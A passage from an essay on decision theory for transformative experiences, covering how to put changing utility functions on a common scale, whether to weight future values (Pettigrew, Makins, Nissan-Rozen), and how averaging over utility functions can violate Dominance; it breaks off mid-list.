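If Go and Stay are the only outcomes on the list, the rule gives Go 1 and Stay 0 under u1, and the reverse under u2. Going is then worth 0.6 and staying 0.4, so she should go. Now add unemployment at home to the list. On the original scale for u1, unemployment is worth 0, Stay 4 and Go 10, so Stay becomes 0.4 after standardization. Suppose that under u2 unemployment is as bad as going abroad, so both are worth 0 and Stay is still worth 1. Going is still worth 0.6, but staying is now worth 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, so she should stay.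 Adding unemployment to the list changes the advice even if she is certain that neither choice would lead to it.

Pettigrew illustrates the same fault with two people. Michael keeps imagining more horrible ways for a life to go. Each becomes his new worst outcome and gets a utility of 0, which raises the utility of better outcomes, such as eating a lemon ice cream. Kimmy keeps imagining more wonderful lives, which lowers the utility of her ice cream. It is hard to believe that either has changed the value of an ice cream merely by imagining other lives.

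After a calamity, some people report low well-being at first but soon report much the same level as before. Pettigrew considers the explanation that they now compare their situation with worse possibilities they had never imagined. This might seem to support the rule, but he points out that it would be a fact about how people report their well-being. It does not show that someone values an outcome more because a worse one has come to mind.

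The zero-one rule also excludes the possibility that a person comes to care less about everything. If the agent became so placid that the best and worst outcomes under u2 hardly differed to her, the rule would still assign them utilities of 1 and 0.

Other ways of standardizing have similar problems, and different methods can give conflicting advice. With unemployment on the list, the zero-one rule in effect multiplies u2 by about 1.67 relative to u1. Equalizing the standard deviation of the values, which measures how widely they are spread, multiplies u2 by only about 1.45 on the same three outcomes. The advice reverses at 1.5, so the zero-one rule favours staying, while equalizing standard deviations narrowly favours going. It is unclear why the agent should follow either method without some reason to think that the best outcomes, or the spreads, really are equal in value.

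### Matching outcomes and matching differences

A less arbitrary approach, which Jacob Ross proposed for moral uncertainty, is to find things that the functions value equally. Two rights-based theories may disagree about how bad various violations of rights are, but Ross argues that they must agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated. If both theories rank one such outcome above another, we can give each outcome the same number under both theories. This fixes the zero and the unit of each theory's scale, and therefore the rest of the scale.

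Pettigrew argues that a person's values do not supply many such points, although they seem to. Police training, for instance, presumably won't affect Aneri's taste for chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But a fully specified outcome includes everything she cares about, so it also includes her career. If she comes to value being a police officer more and being a conservation officer less, every fully specified outcome changes in value, whatever ice cream it contains.

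Less specific outcomes do not help either, because their utility is an average over the specific ones. Suppose Aneri now assigns a utility of 8 to being a conservation officer and 3 to being a police officer, and chocolate ice cream adds 1 to either. If she thinks the two careers are equally likely, eating chocolate ice cream has a utility of ½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5. Once she is a police officer and assigns that career a utility of 9, she is certain of her career, so eating chocolate ice cream has a utility of 10, even though her taste for it has not changed.

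The difference the ice cream makes can stay constant. In the case of the job abroad, the pay rise at home added 1 to the value of staying under both functions. If the agent has good reason to think that the rise would matter to her equally under both, she can reject the tripled scale, on which it would be worth 3 under u2. She needs such a reason because money might well matter less to her under u2.

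A constant difference fixes the unit but leaves the zero open. This often does no harm. If u2 has a probability of 0.4 whatever she does, adding 10 to every number under u2 raises both going and staying by 4, so the choice is unaffected. But suppose again that u1 has a probability of 0.3 if she goes and 0.8 if she stays. Originally, going was worth 3 and staying 4.4. Adding 10 under u2 adds 7 to going and only 2 to staying, which brings them to 10 and 6.4, so going becomes the better option. The zero matters here because her choice affects how likely she is to have u2. Pettigrew wants a theory that can handle choices like Aneri's, so he requires both the zero and the unit.

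His own proposal, the matching intervals solution, compares the change in the value of one outcome with a difference between two outcomes. To see how it works, suppose that u1 is the agent's present function. She might make two judgements:

- With u2, going would be worth less to her than it is now, and the drop would be as large as the gap she now sees between going and unemployment. That gap is 10, so going would be worth 0 under u2.
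- With u2, staying would be worth more to her than it is now, and the increase would be as large as the value she now places on a small promotion at home. If the promotion is worth 2, staying would be worth 6 under u2.

These judgements place two outcomes of u2 on the scale of u1, which fixes every other value of u2. The agent only has to compare differences, not say how intense a desire is in absolute terms, and Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people.

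The proposal relies on his view that the strength of a desire is a real quantity, which people can measure more or less well. Stronger desires cause greater disappointment when frustrated and greater hope when their objects seem within reach, and they lead people to take greater risks. Pettigrew quotes Harsanyi's example of someone who risked his life to escape a despotic government that had excluded him from higher education. We can fairly conclude that a university education mattered a great deal to him.

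If a man risks his safety for the sake of education, that is good evidence of how much he values education compared with safety, but not of how his desires compare with anyone else's. He would take the same risks if we tripled all his utilities. Evidence about the scale must therefore come from something else, such as disappointment. Schulz draws on Ross's remark that how much disappointment is warranted may depend on an underlying scale of value. The agent could ask people who have moved abroad how disappointed they would be to lose the life they have, though some people may express disappointment more readily than others.

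Another problem for matching intervals is that the agent has to make the comparison before she has had u2. A person who has already changed has had both sets of values, but she must rely on her memory of how strongly she used to want things, and her new values may distort that memory. Anyone who doubts that there is a common scale will also doubt that a change from one function to another can be "as large as" a gap within one of them. Pettigrew's method assumes that such comparisons make sense and uses them to measure the common scale, so it cannot show a sceptic that there is one.

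An agent who accepts that there is a scale may not need to measure it precisely. If u2 has probability 0.4, she should go unless the gap between Go and Stay under u2 is more than one and a half times the gap under u1. If the people she asks who regret moving seem only mildly sorry, and those who are glad they moved are overjoyed, she can be fairly confident that the gap under u2 is smaller than that and that she should go.

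### Randell on the value of risk

All this assumes that the numbers within each function are correct. In *The value of risk in transformative experience*, Petronella Randell disputes this for many life-changing choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method assigns the numbers by comparing gambles with sure outcomes. She argues that if risk is part of what makes an experience valuable, having it "for sure" is a different experience.

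She starts with mountaineering. Philip Ebert and Simon Robertson have argued that the dangers of a climb partly constitute its value, because the sense of achievement and adventure would not be the same without them. Climbers value facing the danger, but no climber wants to break a limb or lose a friend.

Randell thinks that the same is true of experiences that carry no physical danger. A new teacher with jaded colleagues may come to share their pessimism, or to care more about their acceptance than about teaching well. If she remains committed to her students, she can take pride in this only because she could really have lost that commitment. Risk can also make an experience worse. A parent takes no pride in a child's escape from dangers that nobody could control.

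The standard method of measuring the value of reaching the summit of Everest requires us to suppose that the climber is guaranteed to reach it. If we do this by supposing that the dangers are gone, we are measuring the value of a different climb. We could describe the outcome as reaching the summit after a dangerous climb, but Randell objects that the climber would still be guaranteed to overcome the dangers, so they would not be real dangers.

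Randell also thinks that a defender of the method cannot consistently count risk as part of the outcome. The method presupposes what Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley call chance instrumentalism, the view that a chance of something good is valuable only because of the good it may bring. They reject this view, partly because winning a lottery can be more desirable when winning was unlikely, even if the prize is worth less than the ticket. Randell thinks that including the risk in the description of the prize is formally compatible with chance instrumentalism but conflicts with the idea behind it.

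Pettigrew suggested to Randell that one could assign utilities to combinations of an act and an outcome, so that the evaluation includes the act's riskiness. His formula already allows this, since it uses the utility of performing an act in a state. Randell treats the suggestion as similar to redescribing the outcome and rejects both. But the defender can reasonably answer her point about guarantees. A climber on the summit is certain that she has reached it, and she can still value having got there when she might have failed, because knowing how the climb ended does not mean it was safe. The gamble that the method requires is still awkward, because it offers her, before she sets out, the certain prospect of a climb that might fail.

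Another defence is to take the utilities from other people. Parents and emigrants who report how much they value their lives have presumably taken the risks into account. Randell replies that they cannot then have arrived at their utilities by the standard method, so the defender still needs to say what method they used. She considers Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which derives utilities from trade-offs between the outcomes of different gambles. Buchak's theory represents attitudes to risk separately from utilities, so Randell doubts that it can capture risk as part of an outcome's value. Randell adds that an agent who relies on testimony may not think about the risks herself, and so may be less prepared for how the experience could change her for the worse.

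The defender can also accept that the method sometimes gives the wrong number. For Pettigrew, gambles measure the strength of a desire as a thermometer measures temperature. They are usually accurate but do not define what they measure, so a wrong reading does not show that there was nothing to measure. Randell agrees that the method is adequate for ordinary outcomes, and that some transformative experiences, such as marrying a partner of many years, may carry little risk of a wrong number. But moving to a new country is one of her examples of a choice that does carry this risk. If Randell is right, the agent with the job offer should not rely on gambles alone to arrive at the 10 for Go. She should check it against other signs of how much she would value that life, such as how disappointed she would be to miss it.

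## Whether to value an option now as one would value it later

Even if the utility functions are on a common scale, the agent with the job offer still has to decide whether her later values should count in full today, when she does not yet have them. The fine-graining formula assumes that they should.

Ittay Nissan-Rozen isolates this assumption in *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?* (2018). An option's value under hypothesis is the value an agent gives it now on the supposition that its value is some number x. The thesis is that a rational agent ought to give it the value x. Nissan-Rozen argues that several philosophers have implicitly adopted this thesis in two separate debates, about moral uncertainty and transformative choices. He holds that it is trivially true in some contexts but fails in these debates.

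Fine-graining follows from the thesis in one step. If the agent should value an option at x whenever she supposes that its value is x, then her overall value for it is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(a) = Σ P(the value of a is x‖a) × x, summing over all values x.

This gives 6 for going abroad, as before. An agent who rejects the thesis can still take an average, but she has to find other numbers to average.

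The thesis cannot fail if "the value of a" means the value the agent now gives to a, because it then amounts to the claim that if she values a at x, she values it at x. This reading fits the man who has never tasted Vegemite, since the toast's utility is unknown to him but already his own. But the phrase can also mean the value a moral theory implies for a, or the value the agent will give to a after a has changed her. Then x comes from a valuation she may not share, and she needs a reason to adopt it.

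### A pill that changes tastes

Suppose an agent values a life of painting at 10 and a life of counting blades of grass at 1. A pill would make her value counting grass at 20, and she would then spend her life doing it. All three values are on the same scale, and she is certain that the pill works. She values the life of counting grass at only 1 even after considering how contented she would be.

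According to the thesis, she should now value counting grass at 20, because that is how much she will value it if she takes the pill. Painting is worth only 10, so she should take the pill. This conclusion is hard to accept, but not because of uncertainty, since she knows exactly what she will value whether or not she takes the pill.

The case would be less strange if the 1 reflected only how boring she finds counting grass today. Pettigrew recalls that his brother, who hated broccoli, refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it. The brother wants food that tastes good, and broccoli would taste good to him once he liked it, so his present values already favour learning to like it. Similarly, Erik wants his trip to the theme park at ninety for the thrill, but by then it will probably not thrill him. Following the thesis would be sensible in both cases, but so would following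 the agent's present values, once we describe accurately what the agent values. The pill is a better test because she would value the same life differently before and after taking it, even when that life is fully described.

### Present utilities only

An agent who uses only her present utilities compares 10 with 1 and refuses the pill. This rule is simple, and under it a drug or a persuasive acquaintance can't give her a reason to do something merely by making her want it afterwards.

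The drawback of this rule is that only the chooser's current preferences count, as Pettigrew's example of Fernando shows. Fernando's pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires, and he cannot reverse the decision if he accepts. He would like to accept, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Under the rule, he should accept, because what he will want when the money is paid has no weight. When he retires, what he wanted before will have no weight under the same rule, and he would cancel the arrangement if he could.

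The rule also makes it hard to choose a life one would come to love for new reasons. Under the rule, Pettigrew's prospective parent should not adopt, however much she would value parenthood once she had a child. Pettigrew wants a theory to leave room for escaping one's current values, "lest a certain sort of parochialism or conservatism sets in".

Defenders of the rule can reply that if Fernando cares now about what his older self will want, his present utilities already include that concern. Sarah Moss pressed this point on Pettigrew, who concedes that the reply would work if utilities merely summarized preferences, since a person's preferences would then reflect everything she takes into account. But he takes desires to be real states, and people like Aneri plainly have different desires at different times.

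Pettigrew separates two kinds of utility. An agent's local utilities represent what she values at a particular time. Her global utilities are those she should use to decide, and they may take account of her local utilities from other times. Defenders of present utilities think an agent's global utilities should match her current local ones, apart from whatever concern she happens to have for her later self. Pettigrew thinks she can be asked to have such a concern even if she does not already.

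### Later utilities only

The opposite rule values each part of a life by the preferences the agent will have while living it. Under this rule, the pill is better, by 20 to 10. Pettigrew calls a theory of this kind the "Unchanging Utility Solution" because its defenders hold that people ultimately always value the same thing, such as getting what they prefer at the time, and that only the means of getting it change.

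Aneri's choice of career shows the problem with this rule. A conservation job would satisfy her present values fairly well. Police work would satisfy the values she would acquire there slightly better, so the rule requires her to join the police, however much her values would have to change. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one would happily give it up for any values that were easier to satisfy. The rule would also rank a version of the pill that made the agent value breathing at 1,000 above painting, counting grass and every career open to Aneri.

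Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will most likely come to love that particular child so much that she would not exchange it for any other, including the healthy one she could have had. Conceiving now would therefore be the better choice by her later utilities. Yet it seems obvious that she should wait, and her being glad afterwards would do little to change that.

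In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child he was dead set against having. He comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and says he is happy about it. Pettigrew uses the case to argue against the idea that influence is acceptable if the person influenced approves of it later. The case is also a problem for the rule of later utilities, because the influence in question also produced the approval.

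It is also not always clear which later time the rule should use. At one o'clock, Pettigrew wants to spend five minutes on social media. Five minutes after logging on, he will want to stay for half an hour, and once he has logged off, he will again think five minutes would have been best. He should stay on if the rule uses the preferences he has while scrolling, but not if it uses those he has afterwards. Pettigrew observes that in such cases of temptation we tend to side with the earlier preferences, but less so when a change is lasting and profound. The pill's effect is lasting and profound, so a preference cannot count in full just because it lasts.

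The rule can also undervalue a person's present projects. Chinara longs to have written a novel, but she expects to lose interest as soon as she finishes. She will never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so a rule that adds up satisfaction moment by moment assigns no value to the project. Pettigrew thinks it would be rational for her to write the novel, since each day's work would bring her closer to something she values. He adds that the rule's verdict can change if each self evaluates her whole life rather than only her present moment.

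Krister Bykvist's "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), which Pettigrew describes as coming closest to his own project, is about choices that shape the preferences by which one will judge them. Bykvist's example is a person who would prefer being single if she married, and being married if she stayed single. He argues that what she prudentially ought to do does not depend on how she would have felt about a life she never leads.

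In the version of the job offer where going gives the agent u2 and staying gives her u1, she will regret either choice. Bykvist's principle excludes both regrets, because each is about a life she does not lead. It compares only the 0 at which she would value going if she went with the 4 at which she would value staying if she stayed, so she should stay. That is a sensible way to choose when regret is unavoidable. But the principle does not give the painter a reason to refuse the pill. It counts the 20 and excludes the low opinion of counting grass that she would still have if she refused. The painter may reasonably reply that prudence concerns only what is good for her, and that she also cares about other things, such as the paintings.

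### Asking which values one would prefer to have

A different answer, close to one Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed, is to ask the agent which preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and has no time for frivolity, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more. That gives him a reason to spend time with a friend whose company will make him value it more. The painter presumably does not want to love counting grass, so she has no such reason to take the pill. This proposal distinguishes between the two much better than a rule based only on how much satisfaction each would get.

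Pettigrew has two objections to using higher-order preferences as a general solution. First, preferences about preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. After the pill, the agent may be delighted to be someone who counts grass, and she then has to decide which of her higher-order preferences to consult. Appealing to a third level raises the same question. Second, he sees no reason why the higher level should take priority. If Giang wants to value frivolity but does not, he could resolve the conflict by changing his first-order tastes, but he could just as well give up the wish to change them.

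### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew himself proposes a compromise in which the global utility of an outcome is a weighted average of the local utilities that the agent's past, present and future selves assign to it, counting only the selves who exist in that outcome. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If she refuses the pill, all her selves value painting at 10, so its global utility is 10 whatever the weights. If she takes it, her past and present selves value the result at 1 and her future selves value it at 20.

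| Total weight on her selves after the pill | Taking the pill | Refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |

She should take the pill if the later selves have more than 9/19 of the weight, or about 47 per cent. That threshold is easy to pass. If she is thirty, expects to live to eighty, and gives every year of her life equal weight, then taking the pill is worth (30 × 1 + 50 × 20) ÷ 80, or about 12.9, and she should take it. (This treats her as having had her present values since birth, for simplicity.)

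Pettigrew considers giving selves more weight the more they resemble the present one, or the nearer they are to it in time. Weighting by resemblance would help here by giving less weight to a person devoted to grass, who is very unlike the painter. But it would also reduce the weight of the devoted parent someone would become by adopting, and Pettigrew wants that later self to count. So choosing the weights has to settle much of what choosing between present and later utilities settled before.

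### The argument for averaging

Pettigrew argues that the compromise should be an average rather than, say, the highest value that any self assigns. He starts from what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation: when we combine several people's attitudes into one set, the result should lie no further from theirs than necessary.

The two utility functions in the job example illustrate this. We can write each as a pair of numbers, the first for Go and the second for Stay, so that u1 is (10, 4) and u2 is (0, 6). Someone proposes (5, 2) as the combination. Its straight-line distance from u1 is √(5² + 2²), about 5.4, and its distance from u2 is √(5² + 4²), about 6.4. The equal-weight average, (5, 5), is closer to both, at about 5.1 from each, so (5, 2) distorts both functions more than necessary.

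A theorem that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti generalizes the example. If a combination is not a weighted average of the original functions, some alternative is closer to all of them, whereas any alternative to a weighted average is further from at least one. Pettigrew calls this a dominance argument, but it is separate from Statewise Dominance because it compares distances between sets of attitudes rather than the outcomes of acts.

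The theorem needs a measure of distance, and Pettigrew argues for the straight-line measure from five conditions:

- The distance between two people depends only on the pairs of numbers they assign, not on which item each pair is about.
- It stays the same if they form new attitudes on which they agree perfectly.
- When they have attitudes to just one item, it increases continuously with the difference between their numbers.
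- If two people are equally far from a third on some items, and one of them is closer on the rest, she is closer overall.
- Swapping two of a person's numbers so that she now disagrees with someone about their order takes her further away, and swaps of the same size take her equally far.

The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose Ben values four activities at 8, 4, 6 and 2, and Anya values them at 10, 7, 4 and 1. They both prefer the first to the second and the third to the fourth. If Anya swaps her first two numbers, she disagrees with Ben about the first pair, and if she swaps her last two, she disagrees with him about the second. Ben's values differ by 4 in each pair and Anya's by 3, so the condition requires the two swaps to increase the distance equally. Adding up the differences between their values fails this test, because the total rises from 8 to 10 after one swap but to 12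 after the other. Adding up the squares of the differences passes, because the total rises from 18 to 42 after either swap. Only the straight-line measure and measures that rank distances in the same way satisfy all five conditions.

The fifth condition is open to doubt, but a more serious limitation is that the theorem does not determine the weights. Using only present utilities counts as a weighted average with all the weight on the present self, and using only later utilities counts as one with all the weight on later selves. The theorem rules out taking the highest value or multiplying the values, but the painter cannot use it to decide between 1, 10.5 and 20.

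It also assumes that the agent must combine the attitudes of different selves, and that every self's view has some claim to be respected. That is a natural assumption for friends choosing between the cinema and a game of darts. The painter, though, might deny that she owes anything to a self who exists only if she takes the pill. She could say the same about the parent she would become by adopting, but that sounds less convincing.

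### Later values that are better informed

Sometimes the agent has good reason to defer to her later values, because she expects them to rest on better information. Pettigrew examines a theory that would extend this to every case. On this theory, there is one objectively correct utility function, and a person's values at any time are just her best estimate of it. Ralph Wedgwood defends a view of this sort. New parents often talk this way when they say that holding the baby taught them the importance of family.

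Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is twenty and might join the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be objectively worth 9 or 1, so she now values it at 5. By thirty she will be 90 per cent confident of one figure or the other, and she will then value it at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She considers these two later values equally likely. Their average is 5, the same as her present value, so it makes no difference whether she uses the average or her present value.

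They agree because Effie satisfies the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed for beliefs. Under this principle, a person's present probabilities should equal the average of the probabilities she may have later, weighted by how likely she is to have each. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70 per cent confident now.

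Fernando violates the principle, because he knows which way his opinion will change and has not changed it yet. Pettigrew finds it more intuitive to say that the principle has exceptions, and that Fernando should act on his present opinion, than to call him irrational. A person who has just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms knows that he will soon hold strange opinions, and he should not adopt them in advance. The painter can treat the pill in the same way, because it will make her sure that counting grass is worthwhile without giving her any information about it.

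Pettigrew rejects the theory of one correct utility function as extreme and implausible. Even so, the difference between learning and merely changing is useful to someone who thinks values are subjective. If the agent with the job offer would learn what life abroad is like by spending years there, her later view is evidence about something she cares about now, and she should give it a lot of weight. If those years would only change her preferences to suit the place, she has less reason to defer to her later view.

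### Lewis on desire as belief

Explaining desires as opinions about what is good may seem to conflict with a well-known result by the philosopher David Lewis. In "Desire as Belief" (1988), Lewis considered the view that to desire something is just to believe that it would be good. Let A be the proposition that the agent paints, and G the proposition that her painting would be good. Count good as 1 and anything else as 0. On this view, the strength of her desire for A always equals her probability for G. Lewis showed that this cannot hold in general if her desires also obey decision theory.

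A simplified version of the proof goes like this:

1. In the kind of decision theory Lewis used, the desirability of A is the average value of the ways in which A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Learning that A is true therefore does not change it.
2. If that desirability always equals the probability of G, then learning A cannot change the probability of G either. So A and G must be independent of each other.
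3. This must remain true whatever else she learns. Suppose that A and G start out independent and each has a probability of 0.5. The probability that at least one of them is true is then 0.75.
4. Now she learns only that at least one of them is true. Her probability for G rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 2/3. Her probability for G given A is still 0.5, because A by itself already guaranteed what she learned.

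A and G are no longer independent, so the supposed equality fails. They can remain independent after every such lesson only in trivial cases, for instance if she was already certain that A or G was true.

The result does not settle whether an agent should value an option now as she would value it later. The averages in fine-graining use probabilities on the supposition that she performs the act, while the view Lewis refuted uses her unconditional probability for G. If we read the supposition as ordinary conditional probability, the relevant probability in the example is that of G given A. It stays at 0.5 throughout, as does the desirability of A, so no contradiction arises. The theory of one correct utility function avoids this proof for the same reason, because Pettigrew also states it using probabilities on the supposition that the act is performed.

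The two questions also have different subjects. Lewis asked whether a desire could be the same thing as a belief about goodness. The painter can be certain that she will value counting grass at 20 without believing that it is good. The other question is whether that certainty should affect her desires today, and Lewis's arithmetic does not answer it.

### Makins on desires under a supposition

A proposal from the debate over moral uncertainty offers another way to set the numbers. Under the standard rule in that debate, an agent should maximize expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of an option's values under different moral theories, weighted by her probability for each theory. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the rule with a lottery winner who can give her money to Malaria Consortium, a health charity, or to her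 family. She assigns probability 0.4 to an impartial theory, on which the gifts are worth 1,000 and 10 respectively, and 0.6 to a theory of special obligations, on which they are worth 40 and 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 and the family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40, so under the rule, she should give to the charity.

Makins objects that the rule takes its numbers from the theories when it should take them from the agent. Decision theory is about how people can best pursue their own ends, and most people balance morality against other things they care about. He therefore replaces the question "how much value does this theory assign to this option?" with "how much do I desire this option, supposing this theory is true?" The rule becomes:

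ED(a) = Σ d(a|T) × P(T), summing over all theories T,

where d(a|T) is how much she desires a on the supposition that T is true. The lottery winner might find that, supposing the impartial theory is true, she desires the gift to charity at 50 and the gift to her family at 30, and that supposing the other theory is true, she desires them at 20 and 60. Giving to charity then comes to 32 and giving to her family to 48. She has not ignored the impartial theory, but it no longer decides the matter by itself merely because it deals in large numbers.

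Makins thinks this also helps with moral views that supply no numbers. The Ten Commandments assign no number to telling a lie, but a person can suppose that the commandments are binding and ask herself how much she would want to tell one. All the numbers now come from one person's desires, so there are no separate scales to align.

Richard Bradley's work on conditional attitudes suggests an objection to that last claim. Bradley holds that a supposition is a standpoint from which one evaluates things, so we can compare two options under the same supposition but not options under different suppositions. Makins replies that people do this all the time, as when someone finds the beach appealing if it is sunny but not if it rains. He adds that we readily compare probabilities under different suppositions, such as the chance of rain in London given rain in Leeds and the chance of tuberculosis given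 a positive test. The comparison with probability is less helpful than it seems, because certainty is 1 under every supposition, while desires have no fixed maximum. The beach example is better, but it varies only the weather and not the person's basic desires.

For someone choosing among future values, Makins's question becomes "how much do I desire this option, supposing I will come to value it at x?" The answer need not be x. On the supposition that she will value counting grass at 20, the painter might desire that life at 3, a little more than before, because she cares somewhat about getting what she will want. She would then refuse the pill. Pettigrew's brother, asked how much he wants to eat broccoli supposing that he will like it, should give a much higher number than he would for broccoli he hates. The question allows her to defer to her later values where they matter to her and not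 elsewhere, and a pill that promised a value of 1,000 would not automatically win. It thereby avoids another charge against the thesis, that it gives the agent the wrong motive, namely having highly satisfied preferences whatever they are for. (The charge that the thesis violates Dominance is a separate one.)

But the analogy between moral theories and future values is imperfect. Supposing that a moral theory is true means supposing that its verdicts are correct, which gives anyone who cares about morality a reason to be moved by them. A supposition about one's future values is only about one's own psychology. It is also ambiguous. If the painter imagines that she has already changed and reports how much she then wants to count grass, she will answer 20 again. She has to judge from her present values while supposing that she will lose them. Paul would doubt that someone who may become a parent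 or emigrate can picture the supposed change well enough to answer.

Makins sets no minimum for how far a moral theory must move an agent, because he is concerned only with whether her choices serve her desires. His rule is therefore very permissive when applied to future values. An agent whose desires are unaffected by what she will come to want can follow it and rely on her present utilities alone. An agent who now wants each later preference satisfied as strongly as she will then hold it will arrive at the fine-graining formula and take the pill.

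## How averaging over utility functions can violate Dominance

Dominance requires an agent to prefer an act that has a better outcome in every state. An agent who averages over utility functions she might have can violate it because she gives weight to later values that conflict with her present ones. She can also violate it when the functions differ in how they treat risk, even if she has no present preference between the acts.

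### Choosing what one now likes less in every state

Suppose the agent with the job offer is certain to end up with u1, whether she goes or stays. As before, the new employer has a one-in-four chance of failing. Her present utility function, u0, puts staying above going in either case:

| | Employer prospers | Employer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Go, by u0 | 3 | 1 |
| Stay, by u0 | 5 | 5 |
| Go, by u1 | 10 | 2 |
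| Stay, by u1 | 4 | 4 |

If she defers to u1, going is worth 8 and staying 4, so she goes. But staying has the better outcome by her present preferences, whatever happens to the employer. Pettigrew's weighted average leads to the same choice as deferring to u1 if her later selves have more than 5/13 (about 38 per cent) of the weight. With equal weights, going is worth 5.25 and staying 4.5.

She can reply that Dominance does not specify whose ranking of outcomes counts. With equal weights, going is worth 6.5 and staying 4.5 if the employer prospers, so staying is not better in every state by the ranking she acts on. An agent who gives each outcome a single number and maximizes the expectation of those numbers can never violate Dominance by her own ranking. If one act's number is higher than another's in every state, its expectation is higher too.

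The objection is therefore that she is using the wrong numbers, as in the case of the pill that changes tastes. It does not show that she is inconsistent. If the argument of *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?* is right, her certainty about u1 does not oblige her to value going at 10. The objection does not apply to someone who is unsure of her present utility function, because she has no separate u0 for the average to override.

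### Risk-weighted expected utility

The other way of violating Dominance involves attitudes to risk of the kind that Buchak's theory allows. Pettigrew's *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk* (2023) explains the theory for acts with two possible outcomes. The expected utility of such an act is the utility of the worse outcome, plus the extra utility of the better one multiplied by the probability p of getting it. Buchak replaces p with R(p), where R is the agent's risk function:

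REU(a) = worse + R(p) × (better − worse)

If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility and the agent is risk-neutral. If R(p) = p², she gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. She values an even chance of 10 or 0 at (½)² × 10 = 2.5, whereas a risk-neutral agent values it at 5. When there are more than two outcomes, she starts with the utility of the worst and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by R of the probability of doing at least that well.

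Such an agent can make the choices in Allais's example, which violate the Independence axiom. She still respects Dominance, because raising an act's utility in every state raises its risk-weighted expected utility.

### Averaging each function's value for the whole act

Nissan-Rozen's "Against Moral Hedging" (2015) offers a counterexample to the view that a morally motivated agent who is unsure which moral theory is true should maximize expected moral value. He thinks it also counts against a larger family of rules, and he attributes the problem to the assumption that we can meaningfully compare moral value across theories.

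An invented example shows that averaging over future values can go wrong too. The agent can accept a posting abroad (act A) or stay at home (act B). The posting is equally likely to be in a city (state 1) or a village (state 2). Wherever it is, she is equally likely to end up with utility function u1 or u2. With u1 she would love the village and find the city worthless, and with u2 the reverse. Both utility functions are on the same scale. She would be risk-neutral with u1, but with u2 her risk function would be R(p) = p².

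| | State 1: city | State 2: village | Whole act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, by u1 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| A, by u2 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| A, average | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| B, by either function | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she averages the values in the last column, A comes to 4.5 and B to 5, so she stays at home. But if she averages within each state, A is worth 6 in both states, which is more than B is worth in either. The rule that favours B therefore violates Dominance.

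Neither function would violate Dominance by itself, and the violation comes from averaging them. A person with u1 would accept the posting and a person with u2 would refuse it, and both choices are reasonable. Under u2, A is worth 3 less than its expected utility because its utility varies so much between the city and the village. Under u1, its utility varies in the opposite direction, so the average utility is the same in every state, but the last column still includes the full deduction for risk under u2.

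If the agent learned that the posting was in the city, A would be worth 0 by u1 and 12 by u2, for an average of 6, and she would accept. She would also accept if she learned that it was in the village. So she violates Dominance by refusing now, although she knows that she would accept once she learned the location.

This can leave her worse off. Suppose she has accepted the posting, and someone offers to let her out of it for a fee worth 0.25 on either utility function. She agrees, because leaving gives her 4.75 and staying gives her 4.5. Then she learns the location and pays another 0.5 to get the posting back, since 6 − 0.75 = 5.25 is better than 4.75. She ends up with the posting she started with, but has lost 0.75. She could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first, but she would then be refusing an exchange that her rule recommends when applied to the two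 acts alone.

### Which division into states the violation depends on

A does better than B in both states only if a state specifies whether the posting is in the city or the village and leaves her utility function open. Fine-graining splits each of these states into two, depending on whether she has u1 or u2. A is then better than B in two of the four refined states, where A is worth 12, and worse in the other two, where A is worth 0. Neither act dominates the other, so choosing B does not violate Dominance.

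This is a fair reply, but there is a reason for the coarser division. The agent could easily find out where the posting is before she chooses, but she may have to live abroad for years to find out which function she will have. The two exchanges also leave her worse off in all four refined states than if she had kept the posting. Refining the states shows that the single choice of B is permissible, but the rule can still harm her over a series of choices.

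### Averaging within each state first

The agent could avoid the violation by averaging in the opposite order, first averaging u1 and u2 in each state and then evaluating the act using those averages. This makes A worth 6, so she accepts the posting. The method always respects Dominance, even if she applies her own risk function to the averages, because she evaluates one set of numbers with one attitude to risk.

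But averaging over utility functions can violate Unanimity, the principle that an agent should prefer an act that every utility function she might have ranks higher. Suppose u1 and u2 are both risk-neutral, and both assign 10 to one outcome, 0 to another and 4 to a safe option. A gamble with an even chance of the first two outcomes is worth 5 by each function, so both rank it above the safe option. If the agent herself has the risk function R(p) = p², she values the gamble at 2.5 and takes the safe option.

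She might reply that her caution is as much a part of her as her other preferences. That would be a good defense if she were giving weight to her present preferences generally, but it is weaker if she has decided to base the choice only on u1 and u2, because she is then imposing a caution that neither function supports.

### Dietrich and Jabarian on the expected value of what

"Maximize expected value" can therefore mean more than one thing. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, study this ambiguity for an agent who is unsure which valuation of her options is correct. They assume that she gives each valuation a probability and that all the valuations share a scale. They describe four main ways of averaging:

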